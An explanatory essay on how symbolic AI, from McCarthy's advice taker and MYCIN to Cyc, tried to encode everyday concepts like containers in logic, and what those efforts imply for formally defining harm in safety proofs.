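# Hand-coded definitions of everyday concepts in symbolic AI, and what they imply for defining harm

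## What it means to define an everyday concept in logic

Symbolic AI is the branch of artificial intelligence that stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to reason from them. From the late 1950s onward, some of its researchers tried to write down, in mathematical logic, what every adult knows about boats, eggs, containers and ordinary days. The largest attempt, Cyc, began in 1984 and took about 2,000 person-years. Programs in this tradition could perform impressively on the problems they were built for but fail absurdly on slightly different ones, and people still disagree about why.

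The disagreement matters again because some researchers who hope for provably safe AI now want a mathematical proof that a system's effects will stay acceptable. Such a proof requires a mathematical definition of "acceptable". If decades of work did not produce a satisfactory definition of a boat, defining harm seems very difficult. Whether that inference is sound depends on why the attempts to define a boat failed.

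### A container in first-order logic

The usual notation was first-order logic, a formal language for making statements about objects. Its *predicates* stand for properties and relations. For example, Rigid(tank) means that the tank is rigid, and Inside(eel, tank, noon) means that the eel is inside the tank at noon. Its *quantifiers* are "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). Connectives such as "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and "if and only if" (↔) join statements together. An *axiom* is a statement that somebody enters as given, and a program derives other statements mechanically from the axioms.

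Containers make a good test, because children understand them early and adults rarely think about them. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, describes a closed container in plain English as an object or set of objects that completely envelops an internal cavity. A first attempt to put this into logic, for single objects only, might be:

```
∀x [ ClosedContainer(x) ↔ Object(x) ∧ ∃r InternalCavity(r, x) ]
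```

In words, for every x, x is a closed container if and only if x is an object and some region r is an internal cavity of x. The "if and only if" combines two claims. Having a cavity is a *necessary condition*, so nothing without one is a closed container. Being an object with a cavity is a *sufficient condition*, so anything that meets it is a closed container. A full definition gives conditions that are together necessary and sufficient, so it determines whether any possible object is a closed container.

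On its own this definition is of little use. To conclude anything about eels, a program also needs an axiom about how containers behave:

```
∀x ∀y ∀s ∀t [ ClosedContainer(x) ∧ Rigid(x) ∧ Inside(y, x, s) ∧ Before(s, t)
              → Inside(y, x, t) ]
```

The program reasons from these axioms by repeated substitution and matching. Suppose someone types in these facts: the tank is an object, it has an internal cavity, it is rigid, the eel is inside it at noon, and noon comes before one o'clock. The program derives ClosedContainer(tank) from the definition. It then substitutes "tank" for x, "eel" for y, "noon" for s and "one o'clock" for t in the second axiom. Everything to the left of the arrow now matches a stored statement, so the program can add the statement on the right, Inside(eel, tank, one o'clock).

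The eel example comes from *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue, 2017). The paper points out that a person can be sure an eel will stay in a closed tank without knowing how eels swim. It also notes that such an axiom supports inferences in several directions. If the eel is outside a rigid closed container at one o'clock, it was not inside at noon. If it was inside at noon and is outside at one, the container was not rigid. A physics simulator computes forward from a complete description of the starting state, so it offers no comparably simple way to draw the backward conclusions.

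The definition above has trouble with some ordinary containers. Davis and colleagues describe a beetle crawling inside a cup and Wendy trapping it by putting her hand over the top. The cup and hand together form a closed container for as long as the hand stays in place, but the definition covers only single objects and doesn't account for time. An upside-down cup in a basin of water can also trap an insect, with the water serving as the bottom wall. A pet carrier can hold a cat even though it has holes by design.

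Whether something is a container also depends on its contents. A paper bag cannot hold water, a cardboard box cannot hold light, and a balsa wood cage cannot hold a gorilla. A better definition would have to relate a container to particular contents at a particular time, and require that the contents cannot get through the walls or destroy them. "Get through" and "destroy" would then need definitions too.

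### Constraining a concept without defining it

Most hand-coded work was not meant to fully define every concept it mentioned. The container theory of Davis and colleagues has 78 definitions and 72 axioms, and the authors deliberately left some important concepts, such as continuous change, without necessary and sufficient conditions. Fully defining continuous change would have required a measure of distance between shapes, which they did not develop. Instead, they asserted one useful property: an object whose shape changes continuously cannot get from inside a container to outside without overlapping the container.

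Davis and colleagues took the same approach to moving objects. A person cannot move an object from inside a closed container to outside it, and topology alone is enough to show this. But whether someone can bend an object through a tight passage may depend on fine details of the object and the hand. So they wrote some rules that give necessary conditions and others that give sufficient ones, leaving cases in between where a program can derive neither "possible" nor "impossible". They acknowledge that the result is "much more piecemeal" than an elegant system of equations.

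A set of axioms like this *constrains* a concept without fully defining it. It rules some cases in, rules others out, and leaves the rest open, which may include cases people care about. The difference from a definition matters when counterexamples turn up. A single container that fails the conditions refutes a definition of "container", but a constraint fails only if it is false of a case it covers.

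Even a theory with many definitions needs axioms that constrain its undefined symbols, because a definition only explains one symbol in terms of others. The container theory uses 107 symbols of its own, not counting its names for basic kinds of things. If each of its 78 definitions defines a different one, only axioms constrain the meaning of the remaining 29 or so.

The theory proves rather little for its size. One sample inference is that an agent can drop a small object into an open container and pull its hand out, leaving the object behind, and the proof takes 300 steps. The sample inferences were checked with an automatic theorem prover, a program that searches for and verifies derivations, but the paper describes the theory itself as unimplemented and highly incomplete. *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) later presented a working reasoner about containers,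 written in the logic programming language Prolog, again for what it calls a toy microworld.

### McCarthy's program with common sense

The reason for taking such trouble goes back to *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy 1960), in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed a program called the advice taker. He presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to a report by McCarthy and Minsky, and later writers usually date the paper to 1959. McCarthy wanted a machine that people could improve just by telling it things, without needing to know more about how it works inside than they would to instruct another person. He defined a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

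He thought a machine that could not take in a fact as a sentence was unlikely to discover that fact for itself. Declarative sentences also had practical advantages over ordinary program instructions: they have logical consequences, their order matters less, and new ones are easy to add later.

His example was a trip to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county) and at(airport, county). Another premise is the rule that a speaker at one thing in a walkable place can walk to any other thing in that place.

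The program applies the rule by substituting "home" for the place and "desk" and "car" for the two things. Home is walkable, the desk and the car are both at home, and the speaker is at the desk, so the speaker can walk from the desk to the car. A similar rule covers driving within the county. Further premises combine the two possible actions into a plan, and a final premise turns a plan for getting something wanted into a command. The program concludes do(go(desk, car, walking)), which means "walk to your car."

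McCarthy's scheme needed general rules with variables. He calculated that writing a separate sentence about driving between each pair of places in the county would take n(n−1)/2 sentences for n places. For a thousand places, that is 499,500 sentences, and he was sure that nobody keeps all of those in memory.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, told McCarthy that the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. One of his objections was that McCarthy had assumed "at" is transitive, so that if A is at B and B is at C, then A is at C. But a person is "at" a desk by being next to it, and nearness is not transitive. If it were, everything would be near everything else. McCarthy answered that he had never meant to formalise the English word, and had used "at" as a convenient mnemonic for the relation between a place and a smaller place within it.

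The reply is right that a symbol in a formal system means only what the axioms make it mean, whatever its name suggests. But it follows that the formal "at" may differ from the ordinary one. The people who will act on the program's conclusions read them in English, so somebody has to check that the two meanings agree in the cases that matter.

Bar-Hillel's larger complaint was that the argument ignored the time of the flight, the speed of the car and the option of calling a taxi, and that making it deductively sound would raise its complexity by many orders of magnitude. McCarthy granted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but denied that the added complexity would be the hard part. He contended that the small example already contained all the conceptual difficulties, and that whoever solved them there could easily enlarge the model.

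### Expert systems and brittleness

A quarter-century later, the most visible products of symbolic AI were expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field, mostly as if-then rules. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough to perform many useful tasks competently, and counted thousands of such systems in engineering, finance, geology and other fields.

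One of the best-known expert systems was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. When used as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and as well as specialists, according to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*. He reported that when a user told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy remarked that the antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then.

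The fault lay partly in the program's *ontology*, the list of kinds of things and relations that a formal system can represent. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Without death in the ontology, no rule could take into account that the patient might die first. MYCIN also had no general knowledge to fall back on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* points out, the program consisted entirely of procedural rules, without even a separate taxonomy of the organisms it reasoned about.

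McCarthy called such programs "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers intended, and they usually gave no warning when a problem fell outside it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, likewise observed that the knowledge in systems like MYCIN often came without any statement of its limits. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared brittleness to falling off a plateau. Human experts also do worse outside their specialty, but their performance drops more gradually because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. This example is invented, unlike the cholera case, but both errors come from missing knowledge. Here, nobody had entered the fact that only living things get diseases.

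If expert systems were brittle because they lacked general knowledge, the obvious solution was to supply it. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave this brittleness as a main reason for starting Cyc.

### Two readings of the history

McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some. A physician would know that cholera patients need treatment for diarrhoea, and would look elsewhere for how to give it. A safety proof may have no such user to supply what it leaves out. Suppose that engineers prove that a powerful AI system will never cause harm, using a formally defined predicate for "harm". A computer can check every step of the derivation, but it cannot check from the derivation alone that the predicate covers the injuries, losses and betrayals that people had in mind. McCarthy had conceded this limit in his airport example, writing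 that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed."

Symbolic AI's record bears on such a proof differently depending on why its definitions failed. The obstacle may be everyday concepts themselves, if no manageable list of conditions can capture the boundaries of "container" or "harm" and each repaired definition meets another counterexample. In that case, a definition of harm should fail in the same way, no matter who writes it or how fast.

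The obstacle may instead have been the methods of the time, when people wrote axioms by hand, inference was slow, and programs could not learn. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explained that Cyc's founders chose hand-coding because machine learning and language understanding both seemed to need a large stock of common sense before they could get started, so somebody had to type in the first million axioms. Davis and colleagues, who thought the work feasible, spent about three person-months on roughly 150 axioms and definitions. They estimated that 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years (closer to 330 at their stated pace), and said it was anybody's guess how much of common sense that many would cover. If labour was the bottleneck, cheaper labour changes the outlook, and failures from 1985 are weak evidence of what is possible now.

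What happened to each kind of failure can partly show which reading is right. Some failures may have gone away once researchers found a better logic or a faster prover, and these suggest that the methods were at fault. A failure that came back after every repair is better evidence that the problem lies in the concepts. Even if everyday concepts cannot be defined, a safety proof could still avoid the problem. Its specification might only need to constrain harm, as the container rules constrain movement, and forbid any case it leaves undecided.

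## How Cyc represented concepts and reasoned with them

Most of what Cyc's builders wrote constrains concepts without fully defining them. They hoped that enough constraints would support the inferences people make every day. They began with a *frame-and-slot* language, in which each concept has labelled slots that other concepts fill. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek et al., 2006) gives the example of an entry for George W. Bush with Vladimir Putin in the slot "likes as friend". This format had no quantifiers, so it could not express "all mammals have legs". It also could not express one person's belief about what another person wants. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, which contains all of first-order logic and allows statements about other statements.

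### Collections and what constrains them

CycL sorts things into *collections*, such as the collection of all cats. The relation *isa* puts an individual into a collection, and *genls* puts one collection under a broader one. Forbus (2019), in *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*, illustrates both with a cat called Nero:

```
(isa NeroTheCat Cat)
(genls Cat Animal)
```

The predicate comes first inside the brackets, so these lines mean that Nero is a cat and that every cat is an animal. By a further axiom, if x belongs to a collection that falls under a second collection, then x also belongs to the second. The program substitutes Nero for x, and Cat and Animal for the two collections, and derives (isa NeroTheCat Animal). Whatever the system stores about animals, such as their need to eat, then applies to Nero.

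Inheritance greatly reduces how much people have to enter by hand. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, note that Cyc can infer how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandmother's mother had, although nobody entered that fact. They also discuss how Cyc could infer that Bullwinkle the Moose and Mickey Mouse are different individuals. A rule that no moose is a mouse would be enough, but the 10,000 most common types of living things would need roughly a hundred million such rules. The team instead connected Cyc to the standard biological taxonomy and added a single rule to assume that two groups share no members unless one falls under the other.

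Other axioms restrict what a predicate can apply to. *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc* (Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, 2006) describes three restrictions on the predicate biologicalMother: its first argument must be an animal, its second must be a female animal, and the two cannot be the same individual. Such restrictions let Cyc reject the formal equivalent of "Julia gave birth to a prime number" before doing any reasoning with it.

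None of this defines "cat" or "mother". Forbus says that almost no human concepts have a precise definition of the kind that "triangle" has, and that the statements people make with a collection constrain its meaning. Those statements can leave much of the meaning open. Cycorp, which took over Cyc's development in 1995, published part of its ontology as the *Upper CYC Ontology flat file*. The entry for AbandoningSomething puts it under two broader collections, purposeful actions and events in which someone loses the right to use something. But selling a car also fits both. The entry distinguishes abandoning from selling in an English comment, which explains that the owner gives the thing up without giving it to anyone else. A program cannot reason from that comment until somebody translates it into axioms.

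In one of the axioms that Matuszek and colleagues print, every member of the collection Victim-UnfortunatePerson was the victim in some event. A program that is told someone is a victim can therefore infer that something happened to that person. The axiom does not help the program work out who is a victim, which a definition of harm would have to do.

### Events as objects

"Ann gave Bob a book" can be written as a predicate with three places, give(Ann, Bob, book), but adding that she did it at noon requires a fourth place. In first-order logic, a four-place "give" is a different predicate with no built-in connection to the three-place one. A program told that Ann gave Bob the book at noon could not conclude that she gave him the book unless somebody had written an axiom to link the two.

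Lecture slides by Pinkal and Thater (2008), in *Semantic Theory*, show how quickly optional details increase the number of predicates needed for one verb. In their example, a gardener kills a baron at midnight, in the park, under cover of darkness, with a shotgun. A sentence might include or omit any of these four details, so giving each combination its own predicate would require 2⁴ = 16 predicates, plus axioms to connect them. Giving "kill" a place for every possible detail and leaving some unspecified doesn't solve the problem either, because the list of possible details has no obvious end.

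The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed treating the event itself as an object. Cyc's builders could then attach each participant to the event with its own two-place statement. With simplified names for the roles, Ann's gift becomes:

```
(and (isa Giving1 GivingSomething)
     (giver Giving1 Ann)
     (recipient Giving1 Bob)
     (gift Giving1 Book1)
     (time Giving1 Noon))
```

Removing the last line leaves a true statement, because "A and B" always implies A. The inference therefore no longer needs a special axiom. New lines can also add a place, a motive or a witness without changing the existing ones.

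CycL also allows the short form. The slide *Representing Thematic Roles* shows two Cyc versions of Brutus stabbing Caesar, one using a single "stab" predicate and the other a stabbing event with a performer and a victim. Reed (2001), writing from Cycorp, said that two-place statements made up the vast majority of Cyc's assertions, and that the team used more places only when a relationship always involved more than two things. A tax rate, for example, connects a taxpayer, a type of tax and a number. By 2009 Cyc had more than 11,000 types of event and over 400 roles, according to *Terms, Predicates, Functions, Connectives, Constraints, Sentences, Rules, Rule Macros and Knowledge* (Witbrock, 2009).

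Matuszek and colleagues test this vocabulary by applying it to the day in December 1520 when Martin Luther burned the papal document threatening to excommunicate him. They describe a social gathering in Wittenberg with Luther and at least forty students, and a separate combustion event within it. The fire destroys *a copy* of the document. If they had written that it destroyed the document, Cyc could have wrongly concluded that the text no longer existed anywhere, as if burning one copy of *Moby Dick* destroyed the novel.

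### Microtheories

A large collection of everyday facts contains contradictions. Panton and colleagues imagine a child who is told that Dracula is a vampire, and then that vampires don't exist. Both answers are fine in conversation. But in first-order logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program that stored both answers together could prove that Nero the cat is a prime number.

Cyc puts every assertion into one or more *microtheories*, which are contexts with their own assumptions. Vampires exist in the microtheory for fiction but not in the one for the real world. The assertions within a microtheory must be consistent with each other, but they may contradict those in other microtheories. Microtheories also inherit from one another, much as collections do.

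This arrangement saves repetition too. One microtheory assumes temperatures and pressures in the normal range for the Earth's surface, so an assertion in it such as "fluorine is a gas" does not have to state those conditions. In a more everyday example from Lenat, people can usually see each other's noses, but in the context of total darkness they can see nothing. When Cyc carries an assertion from one context into another, it must also carry over any assumptions that the two do not share, such as that there is enough light. Lenat compared microtheories to the plates in a suit of armour, which are small and rigid and meet at a few carefully made joints. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

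The contradictions remain. Forbus describes the union of all the microtheories in OpenCyc, the free version of the ontology, as "strongly inconsistent", and Matuszek and colleagues concede that formal inconsistency is hard to overcome in a very large, mostly hand-built knowledge base. An answer can therefore depend on which microtheory someone reasons in. Even membership of a collection can vary. Forbus notes that one microtheory might count an intelligent robot as a person while another does not. If a rule forbade harm to persons, the choice of microtheory would help determine whom the rule protected.

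### From a wet horse to an axiom

Most of the assertions inside a microtheory still have exceptions, so CycL has five truth values: monotonically true, default true, unknown, default false and monotonically false. "Monotonically" means without exception. "All dogs are mammals" is monotonically true, and so are *genls* links in general. "Dogs have four legs" is only default true, because some dogs have lost a leg.

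Lenat and Marcus doubt that much outside mathematics, spelling and the rules of games belongs in the first group. Their example is the rule that each person has a biological mother who is a different, older person. If this seemingly safe rule had no exceptions, the chain of mothers would go back for ever and infinitely many people would already have been born.

Cycorp's *ontologists*, the people who wrote its axioms, decided what to enter by reading ordinary texts and looking for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were "roof", they would take it to refer to the barn. The ontologist asks what the reader must have known, and writes down that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns do not have heads.

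The next step is to generalise each fact as far as possible while keeping it true by default. "Horses have heads" becomes "animals have heads", which Lenat and Marcus call a moderately good generalisation, although jellyfish are among the exceptions. The process also brings out further facts, such as that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another horse. The head joins the body at the top of the neck, faces forward and is about a tenth of the body's size. The one-head rule extends by default to anything with a head, with exceptions such as Cerberus and the occasional two-headed calf.

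Ontologists had to judge how far to generalise a rule. A software tool helped them move up the hierarchy from "different horses don't share a leg" to "different physical objects don't share physical parts". Generalising further would be a mistake, since different objects often share an owner or a price. Even the rule they kept has many exceptions, such as the wall between two terraced houses. Another tool flagged new assertions that seemed to contradict old ones. Ontologists usually resolved these conflicts by working out the contexts in which each assertion was true and moving it there.

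Cycorp also tried using a program to propose rules based on facts already in Cyc. Under one rule in Witbrock's slides, Annie must be a plumber because she is married, is not a programmer and has a friend named Dave who is a plumber. Reviewers looked at about 150 proposed rules and found 7.5% good enough to add to Cyc unchanged. Another 35% needed only quick editing.

### A parent watches a first step

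Lenat and Marcus show how to combine such axioms to infer whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step.

The description of the situation mentions a person p, a daughter d and an event e. It states that p sees e, that e is an event of walking, that d performs it, and that d performed no earlier event of walking. Six axioms connect this to the question:

- **A1:** People love their children.
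- **A2:** Learning that a loved one has achieved something significant makes a person happy.
- **A3:** People smile when something makes them happy.
- **A4:** A first step is a significant achievement.
- **A5:** Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- **A6:** A daughter is one of a person's children.

The program starts by assuming that p is not smiling during e, the opposite of what it is trying to prove. It then combines statements two at a time, looking for a contradiction. A6 and A1 yield "people love their daughters", and combining this with the situation yields "p loves d". Lenat and Marcus leave out the remaining half-dozen or so steps, but they are easy to fill in. By A5, p knows that d is walking. Since d has never walked before, A4 makes this a significant achievement. By A2, p is happy, and by A3, p smiles. This contradicts the starting assumption,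 so the program rejects it and answers yes. If someone asks why, the program can show the whole chain of reasoning.

At least one gap is easy to miss in the English wording. From A5 we know that p knows d is walking, but A2 requires p to learn of a *significant achievement*. A father might see his daughter walk for the first time without realising it is the first, because he wrongly believes she took her first step yesterday with the babysitter. Depending on how the ontologist writes A2 and A5 in logic, the derivation may need another premise about what p knows. Formalising a rule exposes such gaps, and a rule about harm would need the same care.

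### Why the result is an argument

Every step in the example is logically valid, but p may not be smiling, because most of the premises are only usually true. Some parents do not love their children, and some happy people cry. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result an *argument* rather than a proof, which would guarantee its conclusion if its premises had no exceptions.

Doubt builds up as a chain of reasoning gets longer. If each step holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that ten steps all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The first-step example depends on five defaults, since A6 is true by definition, and the chance that all five hold is about 77%. Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If all hundred steps were uncertain, at 95% each, the chance that they all hold would be about 0.6%. For the whole chain to hold 95% of the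 time, each step would have to hold about 99.95% of the time.

These figures can be too low or too high. A conclusion may be true even if a step fails, since the parent could be smiling at something else. Exceptions may also occur together, as when a severely depressed parent violates both A2 and A3. If we don't assume the steps are independent, the chance that ten steps at 95% all hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Many steps in a long argument may also use definitions, which don't lower the probability.

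Cyc doesn't calculate such probabilities in any case. Its first version attached a numerical certainty to each assertion, but Lenat reports that the team gave this up except where it had real statistics. Nobody knew whether the probability of seeing a person's nose but not their heart was 0.99982 or some other number. People building expert systems had ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule outrank another, and this became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team could instead state directly that one assertion was less likely than another.

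### When arguments conflict

Default rules, which allow exceptions, often support opposite answers to the same question. Cyc collects the arguments it can find for and against each answer, then applies further rules to decide which arguments win. An argument from a rule without exceptions beats one from a default rule, other things being equal. A more specific argument beats a more general one.

Lenat and Marcus illustrate specificity with Fred, a Spaniard living in the city of Vitoria. In their example, most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque. These rules give conflicting answers about Fred, and Cyc chooses Basque because Vitoria is the more specific category. There is also a weak argument that Fred doesn't speak Basque, since few people in the world do, but it loses for the same reason.

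Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Teachers are mostly sedentary, gym teachers are not, but a particular gym teacher may be. The specificity rule handles these layers well as long as the specific rules are correct. But it ranks arguments by their form, so if an ontologist had written a mistaken rule about Vitoria, it would still have overridden the correct rule about Spain. Logicians developed several formal theories to make reasoning with exceptions mathematically precise.

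### An expressive language and a fast program

Cyc's designers wanted CycL to be able to express nearly anything that people say. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. A logic with quantifiers can show this difference by the order of the quantifiers, with "there is a king such that for every Swede…" for the first sentence and "for every Swede there is a mother such that…" for the second. People also talk about hopes about beliefs about plans, and Lenat and Marcus think even first-order logic is too weak to express these. CycL borrows from *higher-order logic*, which can make general statements about predicates as well as objects.

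Reasoning in such an expressive language is slow. The *inference engine*, the program that derives answers, has to search for a useful chain of reasoning among an enormous number of possible ones. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions. First-order logic has no general procedure that always determines, in finite time, whether a statement follows from given axioms. Most builders of symbolic systems accept a less expressive language to make reasoning faster. A *knowledge graph*, for instance, stores facts as links between pairs of things and usually has no quantifiers.

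Cyc's team rejected that trade-off and separated what the system knows from how it computes. Every assertion has a CycL version at what they called the *epistemological level*. At the *heuristic level*, specialised programs store copies of some of this knowledge in whatever form makes their task fast. To find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general prover might have to follow dozens of links from city to state to country and beyond. One of Cyc's modules computes all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it can answer in a single lookup. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations.

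Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. For each problem, the most efficient reasoner that can make some progress does so, and then all of them get another chance at what remains. This continues until Cyc finds an answer or runs out of time. When an application ran too slowly, the team showed Cyc's chain of reasoning to human experts and asked how they avoided such a laborious route. The team often turned the experts' answer into a new reasoner. Witbrock also reported that Cyc ran a thousand times faster when it searched only the relevant axioms among its 4 million.

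Cyc kept a general theorem prover as a last resort because it could, in principle, work on any problem. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat disclosed that it had been useless. It had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and records showed the same pattern going back decades. The team quietly switched it off around 2013, and the only effect Lenat reported was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

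A system is *complete* if it can eventually derive everything that follows from its axioms. Lenat had written in 1995 that Cyc gave up completeness for expressiveness and efficiency, and switching off the prover made little practical difference to how complete it was. In ordinary deduction, an incomplete search can miss answers, but any conclusion it reaches still follows from the axioms. In default reasoning, an incomplete search can also produce wrong answers, because Cyc may find the argument for a conclusion but run out of time before finding the exception.

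### What a guarantee would need

Cyc's way of reaching conclusions is not enough to guarantee that an AI system is safe, because a proof of safety needs premises that hold without exception in every situation it covers. Cyc's axioms without exceptions mostly concern how its categories relate to each other, while its knowledge of how people and objects behave consists largely of defaults, which allow exceptions. Engineers could still prove a conditional result, such as "no one is harmed, provided that none of the listed exceptions occurs". They would then need separate evidence that the list was complete and that none of the exceptions would occur.

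Cyc's slowness is less of a problem for safety proofs. Cyc had to answer arbitrary questions during a conversation, using millions of axioms. A safety proof covers a limited set of claims about one system, researchers can spend months looking for it, and checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one. Researchers can also choose a weaker language or a smaller theory, as long as it can still express what they need to prove.

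"People love their children" has exceptions that better hardware or a faster prover would not remove, and rules against harm look similar. Lenat and Marcus want a trustworthy AI to follow principles such as not causing physical or emotional harm, but they immediately mention a doctor who snaps a dislocated shoulder back into place. They expect such principles to conflict, change over time and vary between contexts, and they want the system to reason about which should take priority. The system would therefore conclude "this action is harmless" by weighing arguments for and against, and one new fact about the patient could reverse that conclusion.

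## What forty years of Cyc produced

Lenat started Cyc because two of his earlier programs had stopped learning. The first, AM, began with basic ideas about sets and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. Hiltzik's *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (2001) recounts that AM rediscovered division and the prime numbers, but then drifted into elementary arithmetic and stopped. Its successor, Eurisko, could also invent new rules of thumb. Lenat used it to help design fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years running, but eventually Eurisko stopped making discoveries too. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Lenat concluded that a computer can learn only a little if it knows little to begin with.

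Builders of expert systems already complained of a *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*, the slow work of putting human knowledge into a form a program can use. Lenat expected this bottleneck to ease as Cyc grew. An ontologist could enter a new concept by copying a similar one and editing it. The program could also use its stored knowledge to interpret English. For example, interpreting "the ink is in the pen" and "the sheep is in the pen" correctly requires information about the rough sizes of sheep and writing pens. Lenat expected each sentence the program interpreted to make the next one easier, until it could acquire knowledge by reading instead of having people type it in. He called this "priming the pump", and argued that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows (Lenat, 1995).

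He concluded that AI had lacked enough knowledge. In 1983 he estimated that supplying it by hand would take twenty years and cost tens of millions of dollars, with a 10 to 20% chance of success, according to a 2001 profile by the journalist Clive Thompson, excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*.

### The forecasts

Lenat's public forecasts were more confident than that once the project was under way. Yuxi Liu, a computer scientist from Berkeley, collected them in a 2025 essay, and Tsai (2025) quoted its summary in *Obituary for Cyc*.

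| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, in about 150 person-years | The team turned to encoding what such articles leave unsaid |
| 1989–91 | Reach about 10 million facts around 1995, then learn mainly by reading | About 1 million assertions in 1995 |
| 1995 | Learn by reading and by making discoveries within ten years | In 2006, a Cycorp system for turning English sentences into CycL was right about half the time |
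| 2001 | 10 million assertions from online volunteers in 2002, 100 million in total by 2007, and everything humanity knows by 2011 | 1.5 million in 2002, over 25 million in 2021, about 30 million in 2022 |
| 2016 | "Done", apart from specialist knowledge | In 2023, people still checked every axiom by hand, and Cyc did not learn by reading |

Software projects often miss deadlines, so these dates alone are weak evidence of whether the idea was sound. The number of facts Cyc was expected to need is better evidence. In 1991 Lenat hoped that reading would take over from hand-coding at about 10 million facts. In 2015 he said that Cyc, with 15 million assertions, was 95% of the way to that point, which puts the threshold near 16 million. Cyc later reached almost twice that number, and reading still did not take over.

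A defender could reply that the number of assertions is a poor measure of knowledge, because one well-chosen rule can replace millions of others, as the rule separating moose from mice does. Shortly before 1994 the team cut the knowledge base to a quarter of its size by removing redundancies, and presumably lost little. But if the count doesn't matter, neither did the thresholds Lenat announced, and there is no longer a criterion for when to give up on the theory.

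### The price of an assertion

Liu gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is $6.67 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes in a 2,000-hour working year.

Early assertions cost much more than this average. Stanford Magazine reported in 2002 that Cyc had 1.5 million assertions, which had taken $60 million and 600 person-years. That is $40 per assertion and 2,500 assertions per person-year. Subtracting these figures from the later totals leaves 28.5 million assertions for about $140 million and 1,400 person-years. These later assertions cost just under $5 each, about an eighth of the earlier price. Liu, working from a larger set of figures, also finds a sharp fall, to about 70 cents per assertion after 2015.

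This could be the pump starting to work. It could also be, as Liu also suggests, that most later assertions served particular customers and were easier to write. Formalising a bank's written procedures is much quicker than working out what everyone knows about fruit.

Two other figures support the duller explanation. Lenat estimated that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to draw it out of somebody and test it. On a database of terrorist groups that Cycorp built from 2004 to 2008, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, or one every 36 seconds, by filling in a form with facts such as the year a group was founded. At 80 minutes each, 2,000 person-years would have produced only 3 million rules, so at least nine-tenths of Cyc's assertions must have been added faster than that. Anyone estimating how long it would take to formalise harm should probably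 start from the 80 minutes, because the work consists of finding general rules and their exceptions.

### The statue that survived melting

Cyc's mistakes show what the missing knowledge was like. In Thompson's profile, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after somebody melted it into slag. The team had told it that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid. Cyc applied the same idea to the statue. Written in the notation used earlier, with Melts(x, s, t) meaning that x melts between times s and t, it had in effect gone from the first of these statements to the second:

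```
∀x ∀s ∀t [ Bronze(x, s) ∧ Melts(x, s, t) → Bronze(x, t) ]
∀x ∀s ∀t [ Statue(x, s) ∧ Melts(x, s, t) → Statue(x, t) ]
```

Only the first is true. Nobody had entered the axiom that would have blocked the second, which is that something is a statue only while it more or less keeps its form. This is a necessary condition, so adding it doesn't require a full definition of "statue". Hiltzik reports that by 2001 Cyc could make a similar distinction, inferring that a smashed piece of wood becomes smaller pieces of wood but a smashed table does not become smaller tables.

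"More or less" is harder to express in logic. A statue that has lost its arms is still a statue, and one that has sagged in a fire might be. A statue melted into slag is not a borderline case, so the original error came from an omission. Writing an axiom precise enough to decide whether the sagging statue is still a statue is a different kind of problem from correcting that omission.

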